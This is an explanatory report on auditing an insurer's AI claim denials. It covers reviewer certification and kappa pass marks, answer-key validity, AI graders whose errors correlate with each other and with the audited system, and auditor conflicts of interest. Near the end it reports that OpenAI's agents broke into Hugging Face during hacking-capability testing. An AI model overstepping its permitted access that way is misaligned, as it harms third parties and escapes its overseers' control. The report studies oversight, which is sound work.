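If the whole panel becomes more lenient, comparing its members with one another won't reveal the change. Having the panel rescore files that it, or an equivalent panel, scored in the past can show whether the verdicts have shifted. Pairing each reviewer with different colleagues over the year also helps. Joe and colleagues warn that observers in the same school may agree at a high rate for the wrong reasons, and physicians in the same hospital could easily do the same.

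A monitoring scheme needs enough seeded files to distinguish drift in a reviewer's accuracy from chance. Suppose a certified reviewer catches 75% of wrongful denials, and the certifier wants to detect a drop to 50%. The table shows how two possible rules perform, assuming the seeded files are independent and equally difficult.

| Rule | False alarm if she still catches 75% | Alarm if she now catches 50% |
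|---|---|---|
| Retrain if she catches fewer than 5 of 10 | 2% | 38% |
| Retrain if she catches fewer than 12 of 20 | 4% | 75% |

The certifier would usually miss a serious decline in a reviewer's performance with 10 seeded files but notice it with 20. At five seeded denials a week, reaching 20 takes four weeks, and the reviewer continues to judge live cases during that time. The seeded files should also include some justified denials, because otherwise a reviewer who had started calling every denial wrongful would get a perfect score.

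*Monitoring Rater Quality in Observational Systems* used MET data to test the common assumption that a few scoring occasions are enough to estimate a rater's error, and its subtitle refers to "unreliable estimates of rater quality". A single bad week is therefore a poor reason to dismiss a reviewer. A sensible response to an alarm would be to give her refresher training and a new set of files, and suspend her if she fails again. Someone should also reread a sample of what she has judged since her last good result, because patients will already have received those verdicts.

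### Where do 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80 come from?

None of the AI audit schemes compared earlier has a pass mark in kappa, so a certifier who wanted one would have to borrow it from another field. The popular kappa thresholds are poorly justified.

A pass mark of 0.60 usually comes from Landis and Koch, who labelled kappas from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". They called these divisions "clearly arbitrary" and used them as benchmarks for discussing their multiple sclerosis example. The two neurologists gave different diagnoses for more than half of the Winnipeg patients, yet their agreement counts as "fair" on this scale.

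Bland prefers Altman's version of the kappa labels, which keeps the same numerical ranges but changes "substantial" to "good" and "almost perfect" to "very good". Liu, Brew and colleagues (2014) use these labels in *Automated Scoring of Constructed-Response Science Items* but credit them to Landis and Koch, and admit that the choice of threshold is "rather arbitrary". Bland says the kappa required should depend on what the assessment is for.

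Krippendorff's thresholds are stricter, and apply to his alpha rather than to kappa. He usually advises people who code texts for research to rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.80, and to draw only tentative conclusions from data between 0.667 and 0.80. A researcher can describe a finding as tentative, but the middle range is less useful to a certifier, who must pass or fail each candidate, or to a patient, whose insurer either pays for treatment or doesn't. Krippendorff thought the cutoff should depend on how much harm a wrong conclusion would do.

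The 0.70 threshold comes from automated scoring, where a computer predicts the score a human rater would give. Williamson, Xi and Breyer proposed it in 2012 as the minimum quadratic-weighted kappa, or correlation, between the machine and the human. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues explain the reasoning in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (2023). Squaring a correlation of 0.70 gives 0.49, so the scoring model accounts for about half of the variance in scores, and the rest is error. This calculation doesn't explain why half should be enough.

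Casabianca and colleagues also found a case in which the threshold was misleading. On one test item, the machine passed easily because it had a weighted kappa of 0.86 with the human rater and almost the same average score. But they also measured how much better the machine's scores predicted the "true" score, the average that many raters would give, than guessing the overall mean each time. The machine scored 0.25 on this measure, where 1 is perfect prediction.

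Applying the 0.70 threshold to human reviewers creates another problem, because quadratic weights penalize near misses only lightly. The earlier candidate who graded 100 denials on a three-point scale would pass with a quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.77, despite an ordinary kappa of only 0.54.

The number of categories also affects kappa. If two reviewers are each right 85% of the time, the categories are equally common and mistakes are spread evenly among the wrong answers, their expected kappa is 0.49 with two categories, 0.60 with three and 0.69 with ten. A threshold of 0.60 is therefore much harder for equally accurate reviewers to reach on a rubric with two verdicts than on one with ten reasons for a denial.

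Williamson and his co-authors had another rule that seems more useful here. The machine's agreement with a human should be no more than 0.10 below the agreement between two humans. A certifier could adapt this by measuring how well the senior physicians agree with one another when they score independently. If their kappa is 0.68, a candidate would need at least 0.58. Demanding 0.80 would require the candidate to agree with the seniors more closely than they agree among themselves. A badly written rubric would lower the seniors' agreement and therefore the pass mark, so the certifier should also set a minimum for the seniors' agreement and revise the rubric if they fall below it.

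Research on automated scoring also shows how to prepare human graders before using them to judge a machine. In Liu and colleagues' project, two people typically scored about a tenth of the answers to each science question to reach a weighted kappa of 0.90, and resolved any disagreements. It is reasonable to hold the graders to a much higher standard than the 0.70 required of the machine, because the machine's developers treat the human scores as the right answers.

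### Who passes by luck?

Whatever the threshold, some candidates will end up on the wrong side of it by chance. The candidate in the last section had a kappa of 0.571 (0.57 after rounding) on 200 files. Suppose this is her true kappa, the one she would get on an unlimited number of similar files, and that the pass mark is 0.60. She ought to fail. With the standard error of 0.072 from the simple formula, her distance from the pass mark is

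(0.60 − 0.571) / 0.072 ≈ 0.40 standard errors

About 35% of a normal distribution lies beyond that point, so she passes about 35% of the time. The table repeats the calculation for other exam lengths and adds a stronger candidate, with a true kappa of 0.70, who ought to pass. Both candidates have a chance agreement of 0.65.

| Files in the exam | Candidate with true kappa 0.57 passes | Candidate with true kappa 0.70 fails |
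|---|---|---|
| 50 | 42% | 21% |
| 200 | 35% | 5% |
| 800 | 21% | Under 0.1% |

Longer exams help the stronger candidate much more than they help the certifier screen out the weaker one, whose 0.57 is very close to the pass mark. Even with an exam of 800 files, which would take 200 hours to read, one in five candidates at 0.57 passes. This may not matter much, since a reviewer at 0.57 is only slightly worse than one at 0.60. But a certificate can't reliably separate people with similar skill, and an insurer shouldn't advertise its panel as if it could.

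Second attempts make the test easier to pass. If the weaker candidate learns nothing between two separate 200-file exams, her chance of passing at least one is 57%. The certifier should therefore publish how many attempts each certified reviewer needed, or require retraining and a higher mark on the second attempt.

A certifier mainly worried about passing bad reviewers can raise the pass mark to allow for luck. On a 200-file exam, a mark of about 0.72 would give someone whose true kappa is exactly 0.60 only a 5% chance of passing. But a candidate with a true kappa of 0.70 would fail about 60% of the time, and oncologists willing to spend 50 hours on an exam are hard to replace.

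### Setting the mark from the cost of mistakes

With any pass mark based on kappa alone, the two candidates in the last section would both pass or both fail, even though they made different errors. They reviewed 200 files, of which 40 were wrongful denials. One candidate missed 10 wrongful denials and made 20 false findings against the insurer, while the other missed 16 and made 10 false findings.

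A certifier could instead give each mistake a cost. Suppose that leaving a wrongful denial in place is 10 times as bad as making the insurer pay for care it didn't owe. Then

cost = 10 × missed wrongful denials + false findings

This gives a total of 120 for the candidate who missed 10 and 170 for the candidate who missed 16. To set the pass mark, the certifier can compare these totals with what would happen if nobody read the files. Upholding every denial would miss all 40 wrongful ones, for a total of 400. Overturning every denial would produce 160 false findings, for a total of 160. The second candidate's total is higher than 160, so on these assumptions the insurer would do less harm by approving everything its AI system had denied than by relying on him.

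A reviewer should beat the better of these two rules by at least the cost of the review. If 50 hours of a physician's time is worth 20 on the same scale, the pass mark is 160 − 20 = 140, so the first candidate passes and the second fails.

The result depends on the ratio. If a missed wrongful denial is only twice as bad as a false finding, the candidates' penalties are 40 and 42. The better rule without reading is now to uphold every denial, for a penalty of 80, so the pass mark is 60 and both candidates pass. The insurer has an interest in a low ratio, so it shouldn't set it. But whoever does will at least have to state how much worse one mistake is than the other, which they wouldn't have to do to set a pass mark of 0.60.

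Luck still affects the result. The 95% interval around the first candidate's cost of 120 is roughly 66 to 174, and if 120 is her true cost, she would fail the mark of 140 about 24% of the time. Most of this uncertainty comes from the 40 wrongful denials, because they are few and each miss adds so much to the total. The certifier can reduce it without lengthening the exam by using 100 wrongful and 100 justified denials, then weighting the two error rates to match the insurer's real mix of 40 and 160. This narrows the interval to about 85 to 155 and lowers her chance of failing to about 13%.

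## Does agreement show that reviewers are right?

Every pass mark in the last section relies on the senior physicians' verdicts being correct. If they aren't, a certifier will pass reviewers who repeat the seniors' mistakes and may fail those who avoid them.

Statisticians distinguish *reliability*, which means that reviewers give the same answer, from *validity*, which means that the answer is right. Suppose the insurer's panel reads 100 denials, of which 30 are wrongful. In 20 of those, the patient's record met the policy's conditions. In the other 10, the patient failed a condition that state law doesn't allow insurers to impose. The panel's rubric asks only whether the record met the policy's conditions, so it omits those 10. Two careful reviewers follow the rubric, find the same 20 wrongful denials and clear the other 80. Then

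- observed agreement = 1.00
- chance agreement = 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68
- kappa = 0.32 / 0.32 = 1.0
- sensitivity = 20 / 30 = 67%

The reviewers agree perfectly but miss a third of the wrongful denials. If the seniors used the same rubric to build the reference set, both reviewers would score 100% for sensitivity on the exam.

A third reviewer, who knows the law and finds all 30, would look worse than her colleagues. She agrees with the reference set on 90 files and chance agreement is 0.62, so her kappa is 0.28 / 0.38 = 0.74. She would fail if the pass mark were 0.80, and she would then learn in calibration to clear ten denials that she had judged correctly.

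### Where can correct verdicts come from?

Later events show whether the patient needed the care in some cases. If the insurer refuses a back scan and a surgeon finds a spinal tumor three months later, the patient evidently needed the scan. But under the rubric, reviewers judge a denial by what the record contained on the date of the request, and the record may have given no hint of a tumor. Missing outcomes also tend to be ones that would count against the insurer, because a patient who never gets the scan may never learn what it would have found.

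Successful appeals are more relevant to the question, because someone has looked again at the same denial, perhaps with more knowledge of the law. They could reveal some of the ten unlawful denials. However, a certifier can't assume that the insurer was right whenever nobody appealed, since some patients are too ill to appeal or don't know that they can. Some appeals also succeed because the doctor sent in new documents, in which case the original decision may have been right given the record at the time.

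Experts can adjudicate any file, but if they apply the panel's rubric, they will miss whatever it omits. The insurer could instead give some files to a physician and a coverage lawyer who have never seen the rubric, and ask them whether it should have paid each claim. A random 20 of the 80 cleared files would have a 95% chance of including at least one of the ten unlawful denials. The two reviewers would still have to recognise it, but one clear example is enough to show that the rubric needs another rule.

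### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

It may seem impossible to measure reviewers' accuracy without knowing any right answers, but statisticians have a way to do it when several people judge the same files. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed it for medical records in which the patient's true response was unknown. Applied to the insurer's panel, it works roughly like this:

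1. Take the majority verdict on each file as a provisional answer.
2. Calculate each reviewer's sensitivity and specificity against those answers, and the share of denials that are wrongful.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that each denial is wrongful.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the figures stop changing.

Suppose the method has estimated that 20% of denials are wrongful, that reviewer A has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and that B and C each have 60% and 80%. A calls a denial wrongful, while B and C call it justified. The two possibilities then have these weights:

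- wrongful: 0.20 × 0.90 × 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.0288
- justified: 0.80 × 0.05 × 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.0256

The probability that the denial is wrongful is 0.0288 / (0.0288 + 0.0256) = 53%. Under this method, A's judgment is slightly more likely to be right than the majority's because A is much more accurate.

Multiplying the rates together is valid only if the reviewers' errors are independent given the true answer, which *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls the model's key assumption. According to *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025), this essentially requires errors to come from pure mistakes or inattention, not from biases related to the content. Misreading a date late in the day meets this requirement, but errors that reviewers make because they all learned the same incomplete rubric do not.

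If three such reviewers find the same 20 wrongful denials and clear the other 80, the method will estimate that 20 denials are wrongful and that all three reviewers are perfectly accurate. Reviewing more files won't correct these estimates, and neither will adding reviewers with the same training.

Errors that only some reviewers share can also make those reviewers look more accurate than they are. Medical statisticians use the same kind of model to estimate the accuracy of diagnostic tests. In *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024) simulated four tests, two of which tended to miss the same patients, in 504 combinations of sample size, accuracy and other settings. A model that assumed independent errors overstated the sensitivity of those two tests by a median of 9 percentage points, and sometimes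 by about 40. It also tended to underestimate how common the disease was.

The usual statistical checks detected a problem in 65% to 74% of the simulated data sets, but they identified the right pair of tests only 10% to 12% of the time and wrongly implicated the other two tests 50% to 65% of the time. If two physicians on the insurer's panel trained together and miss the same wrongful denials, they would look better than they are, the insurer would appear to make fewer wrongful denials than it does, and the certifier might well suspect the wrong reviewers.

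*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) also shows that swapping the two labels and the matching error rates fits the verdicts equally well, so the analyst has to assume, for example, that a given reviewer is right more often than not. Newer models allow for some shared errors, and *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues, 2026) tested one family of them in simulations. But no model can detect a mistake that every reviewer makes on the same files, because the verdicts look exactly as they would if everyone were right.

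### Why do physicians disagree about AI answers?

The blind-spot example has too much agreement. Real panels more often have too little, and carelessness is only one possible reason.

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, scores chatbots' answers to health questions against written criteria. Physicians also judged whether answers met the criteria. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these verdicts from 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, most of which two physicians judged. The physicians split on 22.5% of the cases. Since they marked 77% of criteria as met, much of their agreement could have arisen by chance, and the figures imply a kappa of only about 0.37.

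A few harsh or lenient graders did not cause the disagreement. The physician's identity explained 2.4% of the variance in verdicts, and removing the verdicts of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. The criterion explained 15.8% of the variance, and the remaining 81.8% was specific to the case or random.

For 8,526 of the cases, other physicians had already classified the kind of uncertainty in the question.

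| Uncertainty in the question | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Medicine has no settled answer | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Missing information more than doubled the odds of disagreement. Genuine medical uncertainty made no detectable difference, possibly because physicians who don't know the answer can still agree that a chatbot should admit the uncertainty. The insurer could, at fairly low cost, complete files before the panel reads them and let reviewers answer "can't tell from this file". The benefit would probably be small, though, because these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

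The study also can't rule out that individual physicians were inconsistent, because none of them graded the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists who saw the same slides again repeated their diagnosis of atypia, a borderline finding, only 53% of the time. If HealthBench's physicians were similarly inconsistent, much of the unexplained variance would be noise.

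### Do people from different backgrounds judge safety differently?

Background could matter more when people judge whether something is offensive or harmful. For the *DICES Dataset* (2023), Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues had 123 Americans of different ages, sexes and ethnic groups rate the same 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. The researchers dropped 19 raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label.

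The majority of raters disagreed with the company's safety experts on 34% of the conversations. The experts alone found 30% of all conversations unsafe, and the raters alone found another 4% unsafe. The experts help write the rating guidelines, which also cover matters such as endorsing brands. An ordinary person may see nothing unsafe in an endorsement, so the gap doesn't show that the public is more tolerant of harm. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need better ways to separate sincere differences of belief from mistakes and badly designed questions.

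*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger study of AI-generated images. In the main analysis, 637 people from 30 combinations of age, sex and ethnicity rated how harmful they found 1,000 images and the prompts behind them. Overall agreement was low, with a reliability coefficient of 0.24. The researchers had favored images that divided earlier raters, so a typical set of images would probably produce more agreement.

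Differences between groups were real but modest. The probability that a Black rater would give a higher harm score than a White rater was 0.57, where 0.50 would mean no difference. For women compared with men it was 0.55, and for the youngest raters compared with the oldest it was 0.503. Most of the disagreement must therefore have been between people of the same background.

Small average differences between groups can still change the result for particular images. Rastogi and colleagues simulated panels of five raters and counted the images that one group would probably flag and everyone else would probably pass. Among 450 images chosen for possible bias or stereotypes, South Asian, Latino and Black panels would each probably have flagged 24 to 28 that the rest would have passed. Raters trained in safety policy also missed many bias problems that the diverse raters reported. The study didn't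 record the trained raters' backgrounds, so we can't tell whether training or background explains the difference.

### Should a panel train disagreement away?

Calibration treats disagreement between reviewers mainly as error to eliminate through training. Many researchers who study labels for AI systems object that some disagreement is information, and that taking a majority vote discards that information.

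Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, illustrates the conflict by applying Dawid and Skene's method to the DICES ratings. In 98% of the 350 conversations, the method gave one answer a probability above 99% of being right, although the raters had often been divided. It accounted for the division by estimating that raters recognised a "truly safe" conversation only about 50% to 61% of the time, little better than chance. Kohli thinks the method treated legitimate disagreement as incompetence.

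The experiment doesn't prove this, because Kohli compared the method's output with the raters' own split. A method designed to discount that split was bound to do badly on this measure, as the paper concedes. If each conversation were in fact either safe or unsafe, just as a bone is either broken or not, it might be right to discount the split.

So it depends on what the reviewers disagree about. For the insurer's panel, the main possibilities are these.

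| Question | What disagreement probably means | What the panel should do |
|---|---|---|
| Did the patient have six weeks of physiotherapy? | Someone misread the file, or the file is incomplete | Check the record and correct the verdict |
| How likely was rehabilitation to help? | The evidence is uncertain, or one reviewer knows it better | Compare the evidence, then record any remaining range of estimates |
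| Is a 10% chance of recovery worth three painful weeks in hospital? | The reviewers weigh benefits and burdens differently | Keep the split and report it |

The physiotherapy question is factual, so a certifier has good reason to train reviewers to agree on it. The last question is about values, and training could make eight physicians answer it the same way only by teaching them the trainer's preference. If the policy or the law already sets a threshold, reviewers should apply it whatever their own values are, and the question becomes largely factual.

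Many verdicts combine both kinds of question. "Medically necessary" involves a prediction about the treatment and a judgment about how much benefit is enough. Reviewers should score these parts separately, since otherwise nobody can tell whether two physicians disagree about the patient's chances or about how good those chances must be to justify treatment. Even when the disagreement is about facts, nobody should retrain the outlier before hearing their reasons, because the outlier may be right, as the reviewer who knew the law was in the first example.

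A patient still needs a single decision, so the panel should set a rule for split votes in advance. The published results can also show how often reviewers disagreed. Suppose five reviewers read 200 denials. They all call 28 wrongful and 148 justified, and they split on the other 24. The insurer could report that all five reviewers found 14% of the denials wrongful and at least one found 26% wrongful. If it reported only a single figure of 20%, readers couldn't tell how much depended on contested judgments.

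Small panels give only a rough idea of which files are contentious. In Kohli's main experiments, on whether one sentence follows from another, an AI model needed labels from about 20 to 50 people per item to learn which items people disagree about. That result doesn't determine how large a panel should be, but a 2–1 vote among reviewers is weak evidence that a third of physicians would dissent.

### Can AI models supply the correct verdicts?

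An AI grader can read all 50,000 of the insurer's denials for much less than a panel would cost, so certifiers will be tempted to use its verdicts as the reference. Some of these graders do fairly well by the usual standard, agreement with experts. According to Borgohain and Mariathas, OpenAI reported agreement of 55% to 75% on HealthBench, both between physicians and between physicians and its GPT-4.1 model. They also cite a 2026 study of medical tasks in which a jury of AI models had an intraclass correlation of 0.47, against 0.43 between clinicians. They think the jury was probably more consistent than the clinicians, not better at judging.

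Agreeing with a physician as often as another physician does is also a low standard when physicians often disagree. An AI model that met it would qualify as one more fallible reviewer, but a reference has to be more accurate than the people it is used to test.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared several AI graders with human verdicts on 5,003 items from seven benchmarks. On the HealthBench items, the graders matched the physicians 70% to 80% of the time. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a grader that marked every criterion as met would agree with about 77% of physicians' verdicts in HealthBench as a whole.

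On all seven sets of items with graded scales, the AI graders agreed with one another more than with people. For ratings of chatbot replies, for example, the average weighted kappa was 0.66 between AI graders and 0.31 between AI graders and human labels. Noisy human labels, or a shared tendency to mark more strictly, could explain some of this gap. But the graders also made the same mistakes. On items where one of the models was most confident but wrong, the general-purpose models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent.

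Using several models therefore adds less evidence than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had AI graders choose the better of two responses and compared their choices with trusted labels. They estimate the equivalent number of independent graders as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

where n is the number of graders and r is the average correlation between their errors. Ten graders built from five smaller models had a correlation of 0.206, which makes them worth 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206) ≈ 3.5 independent graders. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were individually right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4. This formula describes how precise an average of their verdicts would be. It doesn't predict how often a majority vote is right.

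On a second set of 300 pairs, taken from a safety data set, the same three models averaged 71% accuracy, and their majority vote was right only 68% of the time. A high score on one kind of judgment may therefore not carry over to another.

Using models from different companies may not prevent shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated between models from the same developer, and between more accurate models. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, however, leading models from different companies shared about as many errors as models from the same company. A group of 11 leading and smaller models gave more independent evidence, equivalent to 3.8 independent graders, but its majority vote was slightly less accurate on the main test than that of the three leading models.

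For the insurer, the worst case is an AI grader that shares errors with the system that issued the denials. If both overlook treatments that doctors recorded only in free-text notes, the grader will confirm the denials that the panel most needs to find. This risk is clearest when an auditor uses the insurer's own model as the grader.

Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate AI graders' accuracy and find their shared mistakes. The verdicts on those examples must come from another source, such as appeals or experts working without the rubric. With that check in place, an AI grader could reasonably help choose which files people reread. The panel would first record its own verdicts, since reviewers tend to defer to AI advice, and then reopen the files where the grader disagrees. It should also reopen a random sample of the files where they agree, because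 those files will contain any mistakes that the panel and the grader share.

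## Which conflict-of-interest rules change what auditors report?

A reviewer can score well on a reference set and still favour the insurer on live files, because only live verdicts can require the insurer to pay for treatment, such as six months of chemotherapy. Certifiers therefore also rely on rules about whom auditors may work for and who pays them. Strong evidence supports some of these rules, but the evidence on disclosure, probably the most common, is discouraging.

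### Five ties and their remedies

Payment is the most obvious conflict of interest. If the insurer chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor knows it may lose the client by writing a harsh report. The hope of being invited back is a separate conflict, because it can bias an auditor who has already been paid for this year, or even one who charges nothing but needs the company's permission to see its systems.

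An audit firm that earns $50,000 from the audit and $500,000 from consulting for the insurer on software has much more to lose than the audit fee. An auditor may also go easy on former colleagues or a future boss. And an auditor who designed the insurer's appeals process will find it hard to report that the process doesn't work.

| Tie | Remedy | What the remedy leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| The insurer pays the auditor | Pooled payment: insurers pay into a common fund, which pays the auditor | The insurer may still choose the auditor |
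| The auditor hopes to be invited back | A third party assigns auditors, and the law guarantees access | The auditor may want to please whoever assigns the work |
| The auditor sells the insurer consulting | A ban on consulting for audited companies | The auditor may give up the audit later to sell consulting |
| The auditor used to work for the insurer, or hopes to | A cooling-off period in each direction | Friendships, and jobs that start after the period ends |
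| The auditor helped to build what it is auditing | Recusal: someone else audits that part | Reluctance to criticise a colleague's work |

Disclosure can accompany any of these remedies, but it does not remove the ties. Recusal works best when a tie affects only a few files. A physician on the panel can step aside when a file comes from her own clinic, but if she owns shares in the insurer, she would have to step aside from all 200 files.

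California's privacy agency has proposed a ban on self-review for audits of data brokers, companies that trade in personal information. According to Hunton's *CalPrivacy Opens Public Comment Period on Proposed Data Broker Updates* (2026), auditors could not assess activities they took part in, including the design of a broker's deletion system. The broker's executives would also have to certify, under penalty of perjury, that no one had tried to influence the audit. This requirement is useful because most independence rules bind only the auditor, and pressure usually comes from the client.

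### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence comes from pollution. The Indian state of Gujarat requires its more polluting factories to have regular audits by private firms, and each factory used to choose and pay its own auditor. In a two-year experiment published in 2013, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, changed this arrangement for about half of 473 plants, which they picked at random. For those plants:

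- the researchers assigned an auditor at random
- a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee
- independent engineers went back and repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings
- in the second year, the auditor's pay also depended on how well its readings matched the engineers'

The other plants continued to hire their own auditors. These auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when the true figure was 59%. Duflo and colleagues found that the auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal standard, whereas honest measurement errors would have fallen on both sides of it.

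Auditors working under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to report a false pass. Plants responded to the more honest reports by cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the plants that had polluted most. Most studies of auditing cannot show that more honest reports had this kind of effect.

Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, and they reported more truthfully at the plants the researchers had assigned to them. These firms evidently knew how to measure pollution, so they would have passed an exam on it, and requiring one would not have stopped the false reports.

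The experiment can't show which part of the package caused the improvement, because every plant in the treatment group got random assignment, central payment and back-checks together. Random assignment and central payment removed auditors' reasons to please the plant, while back-checks gave them a reason to be accurate. Without back-checks, auditors with a guaranteed fee might have become lazy instead of honest. A regulator who copies only one component is therefore extrapolating from the result. Another experiment could separate the effects by giving different components to different groups of plants.

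### What would the same package look like for the insurer?

A state agency could draw the panel from a list of certified physicians and pay it from a levy on all health insurers. Other physicians would then reread a random 40 of the 200 denials without seeing the panel's verdicts. If the panel had knowingly cleared ten wrongful denials, there is about a 90% chance that the 40 files would include at least one of them, and on average they would include two.

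One or two disagreements prove little, because honest physicians also disagree. In Gujarat an engineer could measure the same chimney again, but whether a patient needed rehabilitation is a matter of judgment. The agency would therefore have to look for a pattern across several audits, such as a panel whose mistakes nearly all favour the insurer. It should reread both the files that the panel called wrongful and those it cleared. Otherwise, the panel could protect itself by finding against the insurer whenever it was unsure.

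### Bond ratings, jobs and consulting

A credit rating agency grades bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, which makes it a kind of auditor. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) studies a period in the early 1970s when Moody's charged bond issuers and Standard & Poor's (S&P) still charged investors. S&P began charging issuers as well in 1974.

While investors paid S&P for ratings, it rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did. After S&P switched to charging bond issuers in 1974, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. Its ratings rose only for bonds on which it could expect higher fees or whose credit quality was lower, where a generous rating was worth most. This pattern makes it less likely that S&P became more optimistic in 1974 for some unrelated reason.

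The study complements the Gujarat evidence because it isolates the effect of payment. Nobody assigned the raters or repeated their work, and changing who paid them was apparently enough to change the ratings. But the study covers only one switch by one agency, and higher ratings aren't necessarily wrong, so it is stronger evidence that payment influenced the ratings than that it made them less accurate.

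Credit ratings also provide evidence on the effect of future employment. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) examines analysts who left rating agencies to work for companies they had rated. Before they moved, these analysts inflated their future employers' ratings compared with other agencies' ratings of the same companies, but they didn't inflate the ratings of other companies they covered. A cooling-off period after each audit is meant to remove the temptation to favor a future employer.

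The evidence for a ban on consulting is weaker than the Enron story might suggest. In *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (2002), DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam found no association between auditors' consulting fees from a client and their willingness to warn that it might go out of business. Auditors might give such a drastic warning regardless of the fees, so the finding doesn't rule out favours on smaller matters. A ban may still be worth having because it places little burden on clients where other consultants are available, though the burden would be greater in AI, where few firms have the skills.

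### When disclosure makes advice worse

Disclosure appeals to almost everyone because the auditor keeps the client and the reader gets a warning. It protects the reader only if the auditor does not become more biased after disclosing and the reader knows how much to discount the report. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested both assumptions in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005).

In one experiment, some participants estimated the value of coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had a better look suggested a figure to them. The average suggestion was about $16 when the experimenters paid advisers for the estimator's accuracy, about $20 when they paid advisers for a high estimate without telling the estimators, and about $24 when they told the estimators about that incentive.

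Estimators who knew of the conflict discounted the advice, but too little to offset the extra bias. They earned less than estimators who had been told nothing, and their advisers earned more.

The advisers may exaggerate because they expect the listener to discount what they say, or because they feel that a warning has given them permission to be biased. Cain and his co-authors found support for both explanations in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). The paper also tested a remedy and found that people discounted biased advice better when they could compare it directly with unbiased advice.

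Disclosure worked better in the experiments in *Nothing to Declare* (2014), where Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict of interest. Advisers who would have to disclose the conflict were more likely to turn it down. Disclosure seems to help when auditors can avoid a conflict, and to fail or backfire when they can't. For example, an auditor can decline a consulting contract but can't easily refuse payment from the insurer if nobody else is offering to pay.

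The participants were mostly strangers in short, paid exercises. A professional auditor could lose a reputation and perhaps a licence, so the size of the effect may be different for auditors. Readers would still not know how far to adjust for a disclosed conflict. If a report finds that 5% of the insurer's denials were wrongful and states that the insurer pays two of the three reviewers, a patient can't tell whether the true figure is 6% or 20%.

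### Evaluators who need the labs' permission

Developers of the most advanced AI models face a version of this problem. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while being tested on their hacking abilities. METR, a non-profit that evaluates such models, investigated. It took no payment from OpenAI, in line with its usual policy, but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the work (METR, 2026). OpenAI also set which dates the investigation covered.

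METR has therefore already dealt with the most obvious tie, at least for cash payments. But METR staff member Rif Saurous told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them, CalMatters reported. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator behind AB 1405, has heard the same from evaluators who want companies to give them access again. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, she wonders what they leave unsaid to keep their access and contracts.

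Both accounts describe pressure, but neither shows that the pressure changed a finding. They suggest that pooled payment would not be enough, because an evaluator with a guaranteed income would still depend on the company for access to the model.

In September 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter urging leading AI companies to use evaluators who keep full editorial control and who disclose and mitigate their conflicts of interest, Jefferson Public Radio reports. They also suggested that companies give several evaluation groups the same access as the companies' own safety staff. This last idea is probably the most valuable, because an evaluator has less reason to soften a report if a rival with the same access may contradict it. Readers could also compare the two reports, the remedy that worked in the 2011 experiments. The comparison will help less if all the groups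 depend on the same company's goodwill.

AEF-1, a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum (a group of evaluation organisations), sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency. An evaluator can point to the standard when a company offers poor terms, but the company can then look for an evaluator who hasn't adopted it.

*Frontier AI Auditing* goes further, proposing compulsory disclosure of financial relationships, standard terms of engagement so that companies can't shop around for a favourable auditor, and cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between AI companies and auditors. It also calls for a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, modelled on the US accounting board created after Enron. It is more tentative about payment, saying that alternatives to payment by the audited company need urgent exploration. Several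 of its authors work for organisations, such as METR, that evaluate AI models, so they know the problem well but would also gain from a larger market for audits.

### Who else could pay, and who could open the door?

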